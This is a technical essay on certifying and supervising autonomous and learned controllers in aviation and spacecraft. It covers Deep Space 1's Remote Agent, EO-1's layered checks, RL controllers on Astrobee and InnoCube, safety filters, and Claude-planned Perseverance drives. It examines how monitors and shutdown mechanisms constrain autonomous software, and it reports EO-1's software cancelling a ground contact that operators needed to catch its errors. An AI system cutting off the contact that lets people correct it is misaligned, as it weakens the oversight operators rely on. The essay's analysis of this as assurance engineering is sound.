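The process standard, ED-324, is meant to fill the gap. EUROCAE invited comments on the draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) has given a target of 31 December 2026. Christensen and colleagues (2026) still described the standard as forthcoming.

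It is unclear how far the FAA had progressed by then. Christensen and colleagues describe its published document, like EASA's, as initial guidance. FAA staff helped write the ASTM standard, but that does not commit the agency to accepting it as sufficient for certification.

None of this shows that a civil authority would accept a controller that learns in flight, and EASA's summary doesn't mention one. It calls for evidence about the training data, verification of the model and control over its configuration, all of which are easier to provide for a frozen network. The ASTM standard allows for adaptive controllers, but its examples are not mandatory. The people who wrote it noted in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

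### How much credit a monitor should earn

The strongest argument for relying on monitors is that it may be impossible to verify the network itself. Cofer points out that neither requirements tracing nor the usual measures of test coverage can rule out unintended behaviour in it, so the architecture has to keep that behaviour from affecting safety.

Standard methods work for some learned functions. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations up to level C, the middle of a five-level scale on which A is the most demanding, but consider these methods insufficient for more critical functions. Monitors would be most useful for those functions, but a missed failure would also do the most harm there.

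The official documents don't specify how much credit a monitor should receive. The ASTM standard presents run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition to conventional assurance, and leaves the choice to the applicant and the authority. EASA's summary says that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if something else fully and independently checks their outputs. The reasoning is similar, but the statement covers only tools, not a network flying an aircraft. He and Schumann, working from EASA's 2021 guidance, treat risk mitigation as one of several groups of objectives and say that complete certification requires meeting all of them.

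Even with monitors, safety still depends on how often the network fails, which is the objection to relying on them. If a network would steer off the runway once in 1,000 taxis, and the monitors miss one such failure in 10,000, the aircraft would leave the runway once in 10 million taxis. If the network failed once in 10 taxis instead, the aircraft would leave the runway once in 100,000, and the monitors would interrupt about one taxi in ten. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the monitors were this reliable, engineers would need to see them catch about 30,000 network failures without a miss.

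This calculation assumes that the monitors are equally reliable for every kind of network failure. If the good network fails mainly in fog, and fog also makes the monitors fail one time in ten, the aircraft would leave the runway about once in 10,000 taxis. Independent sensors therefore matter more than additional monitors that use the same camera.

Engineers can also reduce the number of failures before operation. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used formal analysis to redesign a taxiing network in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Goodloe argues in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that assuring such systems still requires considerable basic research. Engineers can reasonably credit a monitor with most of the protection against a hazard, such as leaving the runway, if the monitor measures the hazard independently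 and a proven backup can avert it. If only the network can detect the hazard, the evidence has to come from the network itself.

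## Autonomy software in Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1

The Collins taxiing aircraft could stop when its monitors found a problem. Similarly, most spacecraft can respond to a fault by dropping their planned work, turning their solar panels to the Sun and waiting for instructions. NASA had this protection in place when it let onboard software choose the activities of two spacecraft, Deep Space 1 in 1999 and the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) from 2003. On both, conventional flight software could shut the new software down. Most of the new software was planning software with rules written by engineers. The only learned parts were some of EO-1's image classifiers.

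### Hours or weeks without contact

An uncrewed spacecraft has nobody on board to take over, and ground controllers often cannot act in time. A radio signal takes 500 seconds to travel 150 million km, roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At that distance, controllers would see a fault more than eight minutes after it happened, and their reply would take another eight minutes to arrive.

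Contact is also intermittent. EO-1 orbited the Earth, so the signal delay was negligible, but it had only about five ten-minute ground contacts a day, according to the *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* on its autonomy software, and was out of contact for more than 96% of the day. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, note that some deep-space missions have contact only once a week or once every several weeks. Limited storage and transmission capacity also mean that controllers see only part of what the sensors measure.

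### From a fault to safe mode

The part of the flight software that handles faults is called fault protection. Details differ between spacecraft, but a typical response has five steps:

1. **Detection.** Monitors compare temperatures, voltages, rotation rates and other measurements with their limits.
2. **Isolation.** The software works out which component has failed, or at least which group of components to stop using.
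3. **Reconfiguration.** It resets the component, switches to a spare, or turns off equipment that the spacecraft can do without.
4. **Pointing.** It turns the solar panels towards the Sun and keeps an antenna in a position to communicate with Earth.
5. **Waiting.** It holds this state until ground controllers have diagnosed the fault and sent commands to resume.

In the last two steps, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It must find the Sun before its battery runs out, and turning equipment off gives it more time to do so. For example, a hypothetical 500 watt-hour battery lasts one hour at 500 W but four hours at 125 W.

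If a sequence of commands reduced EO-1's available power to an unsafe level, fault protection in the flight software would turn off the science instruments and rotate the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible.

Even when safe mode works, recovering from it can take time from other mission work. On 6 May 1999 an anomaly sent Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project had set aside three weeks from 10 May to test the spacecraft's autonomy software. The recovery used up the first week, and managers took back the third to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. To save time, they also skipped a 12-hour trial meant to build confidence before the main test.

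### Goals instead of timed commands

Ground controllers normally write a timed list of commands for everything a spacecraft does. Remote Agent, the autonomy software on Deep Space 1, accepted goals instead. Two NASA centres, Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), developed it. For the experiment, its goals were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit from pictures of asteroids, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three main parts:

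- The planner built a schedule that met the goals and obeyed a set of rules. For example, the engine could thrust only while the spacecraft held a constant direction, and thrusting needed 2,416 W. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce.
- The executive broke each planned task into commands, sent them to the flight software and checked that they had worked.
- The diagnosis module, called Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. It looked for combinations of working and failed components that could explain the readings, and then recommended a repair.

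Livingstone did not always need to identify the exact fault. If the spacecraft turned incorrectly, Livingstone might infer that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed but be unable to tell which. It could still recommend a different way of controlling the spacecraft's attitude that would help in either case.

If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan that allowed for the failure.

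### One command to shut it down

All messages between Remote Agent and the flight software passed through a small program that was part of the flight software. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, this program stopped Remote Agent by first cutting off its communication and then terminating it. A single command from either the ground or the conventional fault protection was enough to stop Remote Agent.

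Remote Agent and the fault protection could both respond to the same fault. To avoid a conflict, engineers set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower so that it would act first. If it did not resolve the fault quickly enough, the fault protection would shut Remote Agent down and deal with the fault itself.

The engineers concluded that Remote Agent could still endanger the spacecraft by using too much memory, processor time or transmission capacity, or by sending a bad command. They tested the protection against overuse with a script that consumed those resources. To guard against bad commands, specialists reviewed the commands from test runs of the expected scenarios, and software checked them against the flight rules. This review gave less protection than a run-time filter would have, because a fault in flight could lead Remote Agent to send commands that nobody had reviewed.

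### The experiment of May 1999

The team had planned a six-day test. In March 1999 project managers decided that Remote Agent should not repeatedly switch the camera off, because this affected the camera's temperature, and should run the engine for no more than 12 hours. The team therefore prepared a two-day test.

The experiment began at 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The planner soon began searching for a plan differently than it had in the previous day's ground test, which worried the team. They later found that the spacecraft's list of asteroids differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues count this as a demonstration of robustness, although the team had not tested the exact problem the planner solved in flight.

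The team could not rely on real faults, so it fed Remote Agent false sensor readings. The first simulated fault was a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. After the executive's repeated commands to turn the camera off failed, the planner made a new plan that left it on. Remote Agent then turned the spacecraft, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

Remote Agent should have shut the engine down by about 7 am on Tuesday but had not, which was the first sign of trouble, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Other parts of the software were still running, and the spacecraft was healthy. The team sent individual commands through the executive to gather information, then ended the test with about 70% of its objectives complete.

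By late afternoon the team had found the error. The executive ran several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), but its code lacked a critical section, a passage that only one thread may execute at once. If two threads reached that part of the code in the wrong order, each would wait for the other indefinitely (deadlock).

The team quickly wrote a correction, but project managers refused to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They preferred to fly with a known error that was unlikely to recur. Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, including a procedure for achieving most of them if the software stalled again.

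That scenario ran on Friday 21 May with three more simulated faults. The last was a thruster stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to another set of thrusters, SpaceDaily reports. A real problem also occurred when a message about the ion engine's state was lost on its way to Remote Agent, which stopped sending the start-up commands. From then on, its record of the engine's state was wrong. The mismatch was harmless, and the rest of the scenario ran as planned. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the mismatch, but the team had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

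JPL announced the result under the title *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The detailed objectives were capabilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure, and did not include a minimum time without a software error. The experiment is good evidence that Remote Agent could plan and recover from the faults the team simulated, but much weaker evidence that it could run a spacecraft reliably for months.

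### A stall that crossed no limit

The conventional fault protection did not intervene when Remote Agent stalled, so people on the ground had to notice the missing command. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so its health monitors had little to detect. Remote Agent's components sent heartbeat messages, but a heartbeat from one component does not show that another is making progress. An independent timer could have caught the stall by checking whether the engine was still running after the latest shutdown time in the plan.

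The delay did little harm partly because ion engines are weak. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a 0.09 N ion engine would change the speed of a 500 kg spacecraft by about 0.65 m/s in an hour. A 450 N chemical engine would do the same in less than a second, so a similar stall could ruin the trajectory before anyone on Earth knew about it.

### Why the tests missed the error

The threads had gone through the same sequence thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, but this did not rule out a substantial risk in flight. For example, 3,000 trials without a deadlock would still be consistent with a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per trial. If a flight ran the sequence 200 times, the chance of at least one deadlock could be as high as 18%. This calculation assumes that the timing in flight matched the timing on the ground.

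The team did not run many of its tests on the most realistic test computers, because they ran no faster than real time and other teams needed them too. On one of them, the team completed ten tests in four weeks. It ran hundreds more on faster computers with simplified simulations of the flight software. Those tests were useful for checking the planner's decisions but less useful for finding an error that depended on which thread ran first.

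The choice of tests also mattered. Bernard and colleagues explain that they focused on testing the spacecraft models, and tested the general-purpose code that used those models mainly as a side effect. They recommend formal methods, which can mathematically check the orders in which threads might run. Formal checks are expensive, but several missions could share the cost because they would reuse the same code.

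The planner's automatically generated tests covered every pair of parameter values, but they missed a problem that arose only from a particular combination of three: the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time until the next set of navigation pictures. The team later examined how the plan's structure depended on when planning began. In the two-day scenario, a new plan might have to start at any of 172,800 seconds. The team identified 25 times at which the structure would change and ran 88 tests at and around them. It estimated from the results that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of start times, or some 14 minutes in total, and prepared a procedure in case that happened.

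### How EO-1 chose its next image

The software on EO-1, called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, looked for events such as eruptions, floods and melting ice:

1. The satellite photographed a target from a list supplied by the ground.
2. A classifier labelled parts of the image as cloud, water, ice or unusually hot ground, for example.
3. The software compared the number of pixels of each kind with an earlier image of the same place.
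4. If it found a change, such as fresh lava, it could request another image. If the scene was cloudy or unchanged, it could discard the image and request a different target.
5. A planner called CASPER added the request to the schedule and repaired any conflicts this created.

Ground teams still calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and had to upload the details of any possible follow-up image in advance, so the onboard software chose among options that people had prepared. But it could respond in about an hour, according to Tech Briefs, whereas ground teams normally chose targets 7 to 14 days ahead.

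### Checks from planner to flight software

CASPER planned over tens of minutes or longer. It passed its planned activities to an executive called SCL, which turned them into commands for the flight software and reacted within seconds. The flight software could reject those commands. Specialists in each of the satellite's systems listed the ways the autonomy software might cause damage, and engineers then added every safeguard they could build with reasonable effort.

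| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check that a command to turn off follows soon enough | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Schedule turning on and turning off together | Schedule turns only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Turn the instrument off if it has been on too long | Block turns while the covers are open |
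| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and the instrument points near the Sun |

The time limit for one of the two main instruments was 19 minutes. SCL checked the satellite's state before each command, confirmed that the command had arrived, and later checked that it had worked. The autonomy software ran on the data recorder's processor, and a software bridge to the main computer could block the autonomy software's commands or shut it down.

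The layers were less independent than they appear in the table. The same team built the models in CASPER and SCL from the same operating documents, so one misunderstanding could affect both. SCL also skipped several checks on commands that had to go out at a precise time, because data about the satellite's state did not always arrive quickly enough. The flight software's own fault protection was the most independent layer, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge it was not foolproof.

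### Responses to problems that did not exist

By July 2005 the team had recorded about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which caused images to be lost. The most common cause was an error in the model of the satellite. The team had no test system realistic enough to reveal many of these errors before flight. Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail. In each, the software responded to a problem that did not exist.

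| Date | What misled the software | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | A timing bug made a completed processing step look like a failure | SCL blocked one image analysis, and CASPER cancelled another |
| 15 July 2004 | SCL's model required a radio voltage that was present only after the radio was on | SCL did not start sending images to the ground, and refused to delete them |
| 31 January 2005 | Operators turned the radio on by hand for an unscheduled contact | CASPER cancelled the next scheduled contact |
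| 26 February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the report that an instrument cover had closed | SCL sent the command to close it again |

Some of these responses were helpful or harmless. SCL blocked the deletion of images in July, which preserved data that had not yet reached the ground, and closing a cover that is already closed does no damage. The cancelled contact is more worrying, because people need contact with the satellite to discover and correct the software's errors. The team fixed the July and January errors by removing the faulty constraints.

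### Results of the Autonomous Sciencecraft

The team completed its 20 formal flight tests in May 2004. The software began running EO-1 full-time in January 2005 and had acquired more than 3,000 images by August. Tech Briefs later reported that it had flown for a decade.

The most concrete benefit was lower cost. EO-1's annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between the 2005 and 2006 financial years, and the mission manager attributed about $1 million of the saving to the software. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* claims a more than hundredfold increase in science return for the amount of data sent. This figure compares 97,350 MB of images with the 837 MB that the software selected to send to the ground, so it measures the reduction in transmission. It would measure scientific value only if all the data the software left out was worthless.

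### Which parts were learned

Engineers wrote the models for Remote Agent's planner, executive and diagnosis module, and no part of the system was learned. The software searched for plans and explanations that fitted these models. Its behaviour could still be hard to predict, because a small change in the goals could change the course of the search. But engineers could read the rule behind a decision and correct it, which is much harder with a neural network.

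On EO-1, CASPER and SCL also used models written by hand. Most early classifiers compared a pixel's brightness at several wavelengths with fixed thresholds, but some later ones were learned. *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft* (Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2006) describes four classifiers for images of snow and ice. One was built by hand and others were trained, including a support vector machine, which uses labelled examples to find a boundary between categories.

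A classifier could only request an observation, which CASPER, SCL and the flight software then checked. A wrong classification could waste an observation or discard a valuable image, but it could damage the satellite only if other software also failed. These checks would protect less against a learned controller that commanded the satellite's attitude directly, because its mistakes would affect the satellite's motion at once.

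### Safe mode as a backup controller

An aircraft's backup controller has to keep the aircraft flying. A spacecraft coasting through space can stop work without crashing, so its safe mode can be much simpler. Safe mode still needs reliable sensors, power and attitude control, because a spacecraft that points its solar panels away from the Sun will eventually run out of electricity.

Safe mode also lasts longer than an Auto GCAS recovery. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, but a spacecraft usually stays in safe mode until people find what triggered it. A mission can therefore lose days of work to a nuisance activation, which gives engineers a reason to let software such as Remote Agent attempt a repair first.

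### When a spacecraft cannot wait

Waiting is no longer safe when the spacecraft has to act at a particular time. A lander that stops controlling its descent will crash, and a spacecraft that does not slow down enough when it arrives at a planet will fly past it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spacecraft has to slow by 600 m/s to enter orbit around Saturn, and its engine slows it by 0.1 m/s each second. The burn takes 100 minutes. If a fault stops the engine after 40 minutes, the spacecraft still has to slow by 360 m/s. At a distance of 1.5 billion km, a radio signal takes 83 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers would learn of the fault 23 minutes after the burn should have ended. Their reply would arrive after another 83 minutes, probably too late to save the mission.

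For these phases, engineers therefore typically disable responses that would lead to safe mode, postpone handling minor faults, and keep spare equipment switched on so it can take over quickly. They may also widen some limits, because a false alarm could do more harm than the fault it was meant to detect. If a fault still interrupts the burn, the software restarts the engine and continues.

The restarted burn has to end later than planned. If the engine stops for five minutes and a timer still ends the burn at the original time, the spacecraft will be 30 m/s too fast. Accelerometers avoid this error by measuring how much the engine has slowed the spacecraft.

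Bernard and colleagues give Cassini's entry into orbit around Saturn as an example of a sequence designed to continue through many faults without entering safe mode. Missions traditionally prepared only critical sequences this way because the analysis was expensive. One aim of Remote Agent was to make this analysis cheaper, so that spacecraft could also keep working through faults during ordinary phases of a mission.

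Remote Agent's design would have only partly suited a critical phase. Livingstone and the executive could repair some faults while the plan continued. But if the repairs failed, the spacecraft had to stay on standby while the planner made a new plan, which took at least 50 minutes on Deep Space 1. In the Saturn example, that pause would use up half the time available for the burn. Engineers would need to prepare alternative plans beforehand, and a backup controller that could finish the burn or landing if the supervisor removed the autonomy software partway through.

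## Learned controllers in orbit

In 2025 two research teams flew controllers trained by reinforcement learning, one on a robot inside the International Space Station and one on a small satellite. These neural networks did the steering, whereas the new software on the earlier Deep Space 1 and EO-1 missions had chosen activities and left the steering to conventional controllers. The tests lasted minutes at a time, and fixed software could take control from the network.

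### Seven minutes in the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that flies around the cabin of the International Space Station on electric fans. The US Naval Research Laboratory let a network control it on 27 May 2025. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues believe this was the first such test of a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025). Astrobee's normal controller calculates the force and torque needed to bring the robot to a target position and orientation. The team replaced that calculation with a small network and left the rest of the control software unchanged.

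In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe training the network on 10,000 simulated robots in parallel. They rewarded it for approaching the target and penalised high speeds. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour. The tasks became harder over 22 levels, starting with a half-metre move. Later levels varied the target, and also the robot's mass because the team did not know whether the robot would carry a payload in flight.

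The network that flew reached 92% of random targets in the training simulator, while a network trained without the 22 levels reached fewer than 10%. Success meant ending within 10 cm and 20° of the target, a loose tolerance for half-metre moves. The team then tested the network in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on a robot floating on air bearings over a granite table. In NASA's simulator, the normal controller was more accurate when undocking and handled changes in mass about equally well. The experiment therefore tested whether a learned controller could work in space, but did not show that it was better than the normal one.

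On the station, the network attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes: an undocking, two 20° turns, a half-metre move, and two docking attempts, each preceded by a move into position. The undocking stopped short of its half-metre target but within tolerance. The team published flight measurements only for the undocking, so the accuracy of the other manoeuvres is unknown.

The first docking attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a threshold, the software automatically reverted to Astrobee's normal controller, as in a Simplex architecture, and that controller held the robot in place. An operator then started the second attempt, which succeeded.

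One failure in eight is unsurprising given the simulations. If each manoeuvre had a 92% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure would be

$$1 - 0.92^8 \approx 49\%.$$

But the flight manoeuvres were less varied than the simulated ones, and the failure may have had another cause. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot misjudged its position because the station was moving, but they could not confirm this. If they are right, the reversion was less independent than it looks, because the monitor and the backup controller both relied on the robot's position estimate.

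The two papers do not give the threshold, any speed limit the monitors enforced, or a time limit for each manoeuvre. They also do not explain who could abort the test. The second docking took place during a loss of signal, so ground operators probably could not have intervened.

### Turning a satellite with three wheels

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network from the University of Würzburg first controlled the reaction wheels of the 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube on 30 October 2025. The paper describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. InnoCube turns by changing the speed of its three wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. An earlier project on the European satellite OPS-SAT had planned a similar test, but its full learned control loop was tested only in simulation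 and on the ground.

The Würzburg team also trained its network with PPO, entirely in simulation. The team varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15% and made the simulated sensor noise 20% stronger than the noise it had measured in a vacuum chamber. The reward was highest when the satellite was within about 1° of its target. Once a second, the network received the two most recent sets of readings and its own last command, and it output a torque for each wheel.

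The real wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones. After starting, they could take up to 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel. They also sometimes failed to respond near zero speed. The team left these faults out of the simulation to test whether the network could handle conditions it had not been trained on.

In the first test, the network turned the satellite through about 149°. The satellite settled within 1° of the target on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds. On 17 December, a retrained version made seven turns in one 15-minute run. Six were identical 120° turns, which took an average of 69 seconds to settle, compared with 37 seconds in simulation. The network again kept the error below 1° on every axis after settling.

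InnoCube's conventional controller met the same 1° standard on only three of seven turns. Djebko and colleagues caution against a direct comparison. The mission's most demanding pointing requirement was 17°, so nobody had tuned that controller for high accuracy. The conventional controller also moved the wheels more smoothly than the network did.

The 1° figure measures how closely the network followed the satellite's own attitude estimate, which came only from gyroscopes. Before most turns, the software assigned the current attitude a chosen distance from the target. The satellite had no star tracker to check where it was actually pointing. A hypothetical uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.01° per second would make the estimate drift by 0.6° in a minute and 9° in 15 minutes. Pointing a telescope or a narrow radio beam would require an independent reference.

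### InnoCube's Safety Cage

The supervisor on InnoCube was a separate module called the Safety Cage. Before designing it, the team analysed which failures could endanger the satellite. Its main concern was fast rotation, which could strain the flexible antennas and interfere with communication and solar power. These were the limits for the later experiments:

| Quantity | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
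| Wheel acceleration | 100 rpm per second | The software clips the command |
| Wheel speed | 1,500 rpm on two axes, 700 rpm on the third | The software clips the command; the monitor disables the controller if a wheel still exceeds the limit |
| Satellite rotation | 20° per second on any axis | The monitor disables the controller |
| Length of experiment | 15 minutes | The experiment ends |

The wheel limits alone did not guarantee the rotation limit. If the satellite is at rest and the wheel on its long axis accelerates from rest to 700 rpm (73.3 radians per second), the published moments of inertia imply a rotation rate of

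$$\omega = \frac{5.68 \times 10^{-5} \times 73.3}{0.00985} \approx 0.42 \text{ rad/s} \approx 24° \text{ per second}.$$

The monitor therefore had to check the rotation on this axis directly. On the other two axes, a wheel at 1,500 rpm would produce only about 12° per second.

If the Safety Cage had tripped, it would have stopped sending commands to the wheels and, after a set time, turned the wheels off. It would not have switched to the conventional controller. The satellite could then tumble safely, because the solar panels on its four long sides generate enough power in any orientation. This response is even simpler than an ordinary safe mode, which has to find the Sun. Operators would have had to reset the system before another experiment.

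Operators could also change the limits by radio. They ran the first tests live, during ground contacts of up to about 12 minutes, and later ran tests unsupervised using stored commands. Djebko and colleagues do not describe an abort command or say who could have used one. The Safety Cage did not intervene in any experiment, so the flights did not test its response to a trip.

### Inspecting another spacecraft

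A satellite flying close to another spacecraft could hit it, whereas one tumbling alone is in little danger. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) simulated a small spacecraft that flies around another and photographs its surface. A neural network steers the inspector, and a barrier-function filter changes the network's commands as little as possible to keep the inspector within a set of safety limits.

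One of these is a speed limit that tightens as the inspector gets closer. With the speed $v$ in metres per second and the distance $d$ between the two spacecraft's centres in metres, it is

$$v \le 0.2 + 0.0077\,d.$$

The limit is 0.97 m/s at 100 m and 0.35 m/s at 20 m. The constant 0.2 m/s is the minimum speed the rule allows for docking. At 100 m, the inspector's thrusters could stop it from about 3.8 m/s, so the limit is much stricter than braking requires. The margin reduces the danger from a fault and gives the camera time to work.

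Another constraint requires that the inspector, if it loses all thrust, can drift for 500 seconds without a collision. The simulation counts a distance of 15 m between centres as a collision, so an inspector 100 m away has 85 m to spare. If we ignore orbital motion, it can head straight for the other spacecraft at up to 0.17 m/s, but at higher speeds it has to aim to one side.

The remaining constraints include a maximum distance of 800 m, limits on speed and rotation along each axis, and three that depend on where the inspector points:

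- The camera must stay at least 40° away from the Sun.
- One side of the spacecraft must stay below 10 °C.
- The battery must hold at least 1 kJ, enough to run the spacecraft for just over a minute.

These limits can conflict. As Dunlap and colleagues describe the spacecraft, its solar panels face the same way as its camera, so the orientation that would charge the battery fastest is forbidden. With this many limits, there may be moments when no command satisfies them all. The filter then needs a rule for which limits to relax, and by how much:

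$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 + \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i^2.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the network's command, $u$ is the filter's replacement and $\delta_i$ is the amount by which the filter relaxes constraint $i$. The researchers set every weight $w_i$ to $10^{12}$ to penalize relaxation very heavily, and did not let the filter relax the collision constraint at all.

With equal weights, the filter gives overheating no priority over slightly exceeding a speed limit, though overheating may matter more. Dunlap and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights so that the filter relaxes less important constraints first. Someone would have to rank the constraints before flight, and the right ranking could change during a mission, for example when the battery is low.

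Some of this research has moved beyond simulation. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested networks and a filter that enforced position and velocity limits, using drones that imitated spacecraft motion.

### Training with the filter switched on

Engineers can add a filter after training or run it from the start of training. In the inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues trained ten networks without the filter and ten with it, then tested each group under the conditions in which it had trained.

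| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps that broke any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time steps that broke the distance-based speed limit | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| Time to complete the inspection | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Total speed change from the thrusters, a measure of fuel use | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |

The filter made learning faster at first. Without the filter, untrained networks usually crashed, drifted away or ran out of power, which ended the trial before they had learned much. The filter made trials last longer, and the networks using it inspected nearly all of the target from early in training. By the end, both groups could complete the task, but the networks with the filter used 46% more fuel.

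The filter also caused a few violations. Networks trained without it never broke the temperature limit or the speed limits along each axis, but networks with the filter broke each of these limits in less than 0.1% of time steps. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these violations to conflicts between constraints.

The researchers never switched the filter off for the networks trained with it, so these tests do not show whether those networks came to depend on it. Dependence is plausible because, when the filter replaced a dangerous command, the training algorithm still recorded the network's original command with the reward that followed. A network that commanded full thrust towards the target could therefore be rewarded for the filter's braking.

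In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 networks under different combinations of filter, training algorithm and penalty, then tested them with the filter on and off to see whether they had come to depend on it. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. They also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe training methods and found that many comparisons had been unfair, for example because the ordinary networks had to start from harder positions. When they made the comparisons fair, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

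*Learning When to Act* (2026) offers weaker evidence from three simulated systems, none of them a spacecraft. It reports that disabling the filter and its associated penalty made control worse. On the quadcopter, one measure of how far the vehicle strayed from its target tripled. This shows that the filter was useful, but the result could reflect poorer training as well as dependence on the filter.

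A network's dependence on the filter is tolerable if the filter always works, but it removes a layer of protection. A spacecraft might survive a filter failure if its network is safe by itself, but probably not if the network relies on the filter to brake. Engineers may also change the limits later, which could disrupt a network that has learned to fly right up to the old ones.

InnoCube's operators changed the Safety Cage's limits after the first network had finished training, adding a maximum rotation rate of 20° per second. The team then retrained the network with a penalty for rotating faster than 10° per second, half the new limit. The penalty encouraged the network to stay well below the limit instead of relying on the cage to intervene.

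### A route on Mars from a language model

A learned system can also plan a vehicle's route without controlling its motion. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that the models used the same images and data as human planners to generate waypoints, the points where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners usually place waypoints no more than about 100 m apart, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*.

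The second drive covered 246 m in two and a half hours, averaging less than 2 m per minute. Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance’s First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* gives 210 m for the first drive, which would make the total 456 m. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a path of about 400 m.

The model's plan went through several checks before it moved the rover. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reports that engineers reviewed the plan, made minor edits and tested it on a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The rover's own navigation software then chose its path during the drive. A signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have steered the rover around an unexpected rock. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that lets planners see why the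 software chose one path over another.

Accounts differ on how much of the final command file the model wrote. Anthropic says Claude wrote the commands, and R&D World reports that it generated waypoints in the rover's command language, but Particle.news says engineers converted the plan into that language. The model was not on board the rover and could not react to anything during the drive.

The two drives are good evidence that a language model can produce a draft that experts need to change only slightly. They are weaker evidence about what would happen without the experts, since even a minor edit might have prevented an accident. A simulation also protects only against the hazards it represents. R&D World reports that NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got free. A simulated drive across soil like that will look safe unless the simulation models how soft it is.

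### From fifteen minutes to months

The InnoCube and Astrobee flights showed that networks trained in simulation can control real hardware in space, but they provide much less evidence about reliability. Djebko and colleagues describe 16 manoeuvres by their networks, none of which triggered the Safety Cage. Even if these manoeuvres are a fair sample, a trigger rate as high as one in six is consistent with this result at 95% confidence. The sample is also small compared with a year of continuous operation, which contains about 35,000 periods of 15 minutes.

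Some problems also take longer than 15 minutes to appear. Small outside forces gradually add rotation, which the wheels absorb by spinning faster until they reach their maximum speed. Satellites in low orbit commonly slow the wheels using magnetic coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field. The first InnoCube network originally had a second part to control these coils, but testing it would have taken more than 2,000 seconds, so the team flew only the part that controlled the wheels.

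InnoCube would probably need this function fairly soon. The satellite is slightly magnetic, and according to the published figures, the coils in use could not cancel about 0.11 A·m² of its magnetic moment. In a typical field of 30 microtesla, this produces a torque of up to 3.3 millionths of a newton-metre. If that torque always acted around the satellite's long axis, the wheel on that axis would go from rest to its 700 rpm limit in about 21 minutes. The real torque changes direction as the satellite orbits, so the wheel would normally take longer.

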